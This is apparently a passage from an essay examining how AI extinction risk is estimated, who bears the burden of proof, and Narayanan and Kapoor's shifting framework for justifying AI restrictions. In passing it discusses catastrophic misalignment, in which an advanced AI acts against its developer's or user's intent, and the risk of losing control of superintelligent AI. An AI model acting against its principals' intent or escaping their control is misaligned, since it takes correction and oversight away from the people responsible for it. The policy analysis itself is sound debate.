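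The difference between reactors and extinction comes from how far people can move an input before they contradict the evidence. An engineer who said that half of all pump failures have a shared cause would have to explain away hundreds of failure reports, but specialists can put the last two links to extinction at 10 percent or at 0.1 percent without contradicting any record. The form of the calculation doesn't explain the difference, because when an analyst multiplies a chain of probabilities, doubling any one of them doubles the result, whatever the subject.

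The test has a weakness, since somebody has to choose the alternatives. If engineers thought the roof damage could be anywhere from 10 to 60 percent, the insurer's loss would range from $320 to $2,320 a year, a factor of about seven instead of 1.3. Taking the range from independent experts would make the choice less arbitrary, but it would still require judgment.

An unstable estimate can also be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.1 percent, so advisers who put the chance at 3 percent and 0.3 percent should both support it. If the rule cost $10 billion, the break-even chance would be 1 percent, and they would disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how high a probability of doom a well-meaning planner would accept in exchange for faster growth,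 instead of estimating the probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that when nobody can estimate the probability precisely, researchers should ask which assumptions matter and which measures would work across a range of plausible conditions.

These approaches still require an estimate of what a policy would achieve, and the "tenth" in the example is a guess. Another reader of the 2024 essay argued that estimating a policy's effect is especially hard for AI. With asteroids, analysts can leave human action out, and with climate change they can compare a policy with business as usual. AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want that, so it is unclear what would happen without a safety policy.

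### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk from AI, but none why they might underestimate it. They defend this in a footnote, arguing that the burden of proof falls on the people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if anyone used those to argue for restrictions.

Aryeh Englander objected in a comment under the essay that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions on AI development "are likely to increase x-risk". He asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. Hickman likewise asked by how much the restrictions would increase it.

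The objection succeeds against the claim that restricting AI companies would be dangerous. A burden of proof determines what to do while nobody has proved anything, so it may support leaving the companies alone, but it cannot show that the claim is true. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that restrictions would leave fewer companies with powerful AI, and that a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone, much as worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. This is a sensible argument from analogy, but it contains no count or calculation, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's own classification it is a judgment. They could drop it without weakening the case from legitimacy.

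Critics have also questioned the reference class behind Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view of AI. *AI is not normal technology* objects that they infer AI is continuous with past technologies from the premise that its effects arrive gradually. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that premise, and describes doctors who already type treatment plans into chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently use past technologies to predict how fast businesses adopt AI, where there are many cases, and still deny that any case resembles extinction. But the choice of reference class remains open to dispute. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an earlier blog post on the same kind of argument, mentions the term "reference class tennis" for trading such comparisons.

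Others would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that people who dismiss the risk must either be confident that it is negligible or think it right to ignore a non-negligible risk, and that both positions are unreasonable. *Radical Optionality* warns that waiting for certainty is also risky.

This dispute is mostly about whose complaint comes first. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the company that a government stops from releasing a model, and ask what reasons the company could reasonably reject. One could also start from a person whom the model might harm and who never agreed to the danger. That person could reasonably reject "nobody has shown that the risk is large" as a reason for being exposed to it. Drug regulators take the second approach and require manufacturers to show that a medicine is safe before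 they sell it. Neither the liberal principle alone nor better estimates of the probability would settle whose complaint comes first.

### From three categories to a scale

Narayanan and Kapoor have since relied less on the three categories. *AI as Normal Technology* repeats them briefly, then introduces "speculative" risks, for which the true risk might be zero and research could establish whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent, is also speculative by their definition. Nuclear war is not, even if an analyst's estimate of 10 percent for the next decade is pure judgment. The new distinction therefore does not match the old categories, since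 the asteroid risk had a good model estimate and counts as speculative, while nuclear war has only a judgment estimate and does not.

They also recommend robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Many of their proposals, such as whistleblower protection and early warning systems, meet this test. But they cautiously recommend promoting open releases of AI models, which they admit might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That policy could do harm if their view of AI is wrong, and restrictions could do harm if it is right, so their preference for openness must rest mainly on the special weight they give to freedom.

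In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor replaced a simple yes or no with a scale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says a policy is harder to justify if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Narayanan and Kapoor say that precaution is sometimes warranted. They place voluntary testing before release fairly low on the scale and call export controls on chips modest. The source of a probability is not one of the three criteria, although the first still makes policies that address observed harms easier to justify.

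They apply the scale to misuse, where a criminal uses the company's system to harm the victim. For misalignment, the second criterion would count less against a restriction, because no criminal is involved and the company built the system that does the harm. A company could therefore have a weaker complaint about rules against loss of control than about rules against misuse, even though the evidence for loss of control is thinner.

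Their latest work is mostly about gathering evidence. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the view of AI as a normal technology holds unless a break comes, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a nonprofit that will measure progress toward it. In their first tests, which they plan to repeat regularly with better models, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Results like these could replace some of the guesswork about whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people, but much less of the guesswork about whether people could control it.
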